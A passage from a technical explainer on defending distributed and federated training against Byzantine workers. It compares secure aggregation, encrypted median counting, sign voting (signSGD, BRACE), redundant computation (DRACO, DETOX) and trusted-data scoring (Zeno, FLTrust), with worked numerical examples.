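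A Byzantine worker in charge of some parameters can report any result for them. Ring all-reduce has the same weakness, because any worker can alter the sums it passes on. Both methods therefore protect training only if workers follow the communication steps correctly or other workers can check that they do.

### Adding gradients under encryption

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct training examples from gradients with high accuracy. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the gradients.

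A common design uses random masks. Suppose three workers want to add the numbers 2, 3 and 100. Workers 1 and 2 secretly agree on the mask 40, workers 1 and 3 on 15, and workers 2 and 3 on 8. In each pair, the first worker adds the mask and the second subtracts it. The server receives 57, −29 and 77. The masks cancel in the sum, which is 105. (Real systems draw the masks from a large range and let the numbers wrap around, so that a single masked number reveals nothing.)

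Because secure aggregation reveals only the total of 105, the server can't detect that one worker sent 100. The total would be the same if every worker had sent 35, but the median would then be 35 instead of 3. Most robust rules need the individual values that secure aggregation hides.

One workaround is to reveal the totals of small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Zhu and colleagues propose this for a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer private information, and the framework *DSFL* (2025) uses group-based secure aggregation with two servers. Robustness then conflicts with privacy, because the server needs more than 2f groups, as with the geometric median of group means, and using more groups leaves fewer workers in each. With 100 workers, f = 10 and 25 equal groups, each worker's gradient is hidden among only three others.

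Another workaround is to compute the robust rule under encryption, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is slow. Touat and colleagues avoid most of this work by finding the median through counting. Suppose five workers hold the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and everybody knows that they lie between 0 and 8. The protocol first counts how many values are at most 4. Four are, which is a majority, so the median is at most 4. Only one value is at most 2, so the median is above 2. Three values are at most 3, so the median is at most 3. Each count halves the interval, so 20 counts reduce an interval of length 2 to about two millionths.

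Each worker compares its own value with the threshold and contributes a 0 or a 1, so the encrypted computation is mostly addition. A Byzantine worker can give a false answer, but only a 0 or a 1, because small committees of participants check that b(1 − b) = 0 for every answer b without learning b. The committees form a tree and pass the counts upwards, so the protocol needs no central server. In tests with up to a million participants, the busiest participant sent close to a thousand times less data than under the nearest competing method.

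The protocol requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be Byzantine, although the median itself tolerates almost half. It also needs about 20 rounds of counting for every update. Touat and colleagues add noise to each count so that the published results reveal little about any one participant. The privacy guarantee has to cover every count in the training run. A million parameters, 100 updates and 20 counts per update make two billion counts. If the paper's privacy budget ρ is 1, its formula gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of about 32,000. This is 3 per cent of a million participants but almost a third of 100,000. The private version therefore suits very large populations or much smaller models.

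### Voting on signs

In signSGD with majority vote, each worker sends the sign of its gradient, +1 or −1, for each parameter, and the update is the majority sign. Aggregation needs only one count per parameter. With an odd number of workers and no zero gradient values, the result is the sign of the coordinate-wise median. The vote is a non-linear aggregation rule, and a Byzantine worker gets one vote per parameter however large its gradient values are. Each worker also sends one bit per parameter instead of the usual 32.

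Fang and colleagues adapt all-reduce by passing sums of signs around a ring. Their method, BRACE, sets a parameter's update to +1 if the sum of the signs exceeds a threshold, and to −1 otherwise. It sends about half as much data as ordinary ring all-reduce with 32-bit numbers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The table shows the test error in per cent without an attack and under the worst of eight attacks.

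| Rule | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24 | 89 |
| Krum | 26 | 62 |
| Trimmed mean | 25 | 53 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 26 | 44 |
| Majority vote on signs | 24 | 38 |
| BRACE | 24 | 26 |

The attackers changed their gradients before the ring started and then passed on the sums correctly. Fang and colleagues say that a separate integrity system could force attackers to pass on the sums correctly.

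BRACE's threshold also treats the two signs unequally. For the three gradients (5, 2, −10), (8, −4, 7) and (9, 3, 8), the signs add up to 3, 1 and 1. A simple majority gives +1 for every parameter, which matches the signs of the average. With the paper's illustrative threshold of 2, the update is (1, −1, −1), so two of the three parameters move the wrong way. The experiments used a threshold of 5, so a parameter with 52 positive and 48 negative votes would also get −1. The low test errors suggest this did little harm there, but the paper's reasoning about stronger consensus doesn't justify the asymmetry.

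All sign votes discard the size of the gradients. If two honest workers send 1 and a third sends −10, the vote is +1 although the average is about −2.7. When workers hold different data, the vote can have the opposite sign from the average in every round, even without an attacker. The vote also has no finite κ, since it returns 1 even if all the workers send 0.001. The server has to reduce the step size over time, or the parameters keep jumping back and forth around the minimum.

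### Repeating the work

If several workers compute the same gradient, the server can check them against one another. DRACO, a framework from 2018, does this with techniques from error-correcting codes. In its simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives every member of a group the same training examples. For instance, 15 workers with f = 2 form three groups of five. At least three workers in each group are honest and send identical vectors, so the server can take the majority's vector and average the results of the three groups. (Its other version sends coded combinations of gradients, which the server decodes.)

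The result is exactly the average that the groups would have produced without an attack. It has no error proportional to κ, because the server compares gradients computed on the same examples and doesn't have to separate honest variation from attacks. However, the workers must process every example 2f + 1 times. According to Damaskinos and colleagues, encoding and decoding can also take several times as long as the ordinary gradient computation. In their tests, DRACO processed batches at least ten times more slowly than their own system, though the two systems used different software.

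The workers must also have access to the same examples, which rules out training on private data. An exact vote requires reproducible arithmetic too, because rounding can make the gradients of two honest machines differ slightly if they add numbers in a different order.

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the amount of repeated work by combining it with robust aggregation. The workers in each small group compute the same gradient and vote on the result, and the server then applies a robust rule to the groups' results. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and the server forms random groups of three, attackers hold a majority in about 2.8 per cent of the groups. The robust rule therefore receives far fewer bad vectors, and only three workers need to compute each gradient.

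This calculation assumes that the attacker can't choose which groups its workers are in. *ByzShield* (2020) warns that an attacker who knows the whole system and picks its workers carefully can easily disrupt such schemes. With 99 workers in groups of three, ten Byzantine workers placed two to a group control five of the 33 votes, or about 15 per cent, though they make up only about 10 per cent of the workers. The server can prevent this by drawing new groups at random after the attacker has chosen its workers.

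### Checking against trusted data

A server that has some clean data can score each received vector directly. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed in 2019, estimates how much an update with each vector would reduce the loss on a small trusted sample. It subtracts a penalty for long vectors and averages the vectors with the best scores.

FLTrust, from 2021, uses the trusted data to compute a reference gradient g₀:

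1. The server measures the cosine of the angle between each worker's vector and g₀. This is the worker's trust score, but negative values count as zero.
2. It rescales every vector to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled vectors, weighted by their trust scores.

In the running example with five workers, suppose g₀ is (0.9, 0.1). The honest vectors all have scores above 0.99. The Byzantine vector (−6, 4) points away from g₀, so its score is zero.

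These methods can work even if most workers are Byzantine, because the reference doesn't come from a vote. FLTrust's update never points in a direction that increases the loss on the trusted sample, though attackers can still push it in directions perpendicular to g₀. FLTrust also falls outside the theory of (f, κ)-robustness, which requires zero error when the honest workers agree. If all the workers send the same vector and it is twice as long as g₀, FLTrust halves it. Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because the clean data they typically need are often unavailable, citing Zeno and a 2026 paper by Molodtsov and colleagues as examples.

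The trusted sample also has to represent the honest workers' data. In the earlier digit example, where each digit has its own feature, a server whose sample contains no threes would give the worker with the threes a trust score of zero. A more representative sample avoids this, but Chen and colleagues point out that it may create a privacy problem, because it has to resemble the data that the workers want to keep private.

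### When an alternative is better

Repeating the work makes most sense in a datacentre with very few expected faults, when the operator needs the exact gradient. It triples the computation when f = 1 and multiplies it by 21 when f = 10. But a server that can give several workers the same examples can usually also give each worker a random sample of all the data. The honest gradients then differ only by noise, which is the easiest case for a robust rule. Without an attack, a trimmed mean that discards a tenth of the values at each end needs about 6 per cent more examples to match the variance of the average. Under attack some error remains, but larger batches and momentum reduce it.

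Trusted data are more valuable in an open network, where an attacker may register enough false workers to form a majority. No rule that only compares the workers' vectors can defend against such a majority. A company training a keyboard model might be able to collect a suitable sample from paid volunteers, but a group of hospitals with very different patients might not. Sign voting is attractive when communication is the bottleneck and the workers' data are similar enough that the majority's sign matches the sign of the average.

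Often none of these conditions holds. The workers' data are private and differ from worker to worker, and the server has no reliable sample of its own. The server can then only compare the vectors it receives, so robust aggregation remains the usual choice despite its drawbacks.
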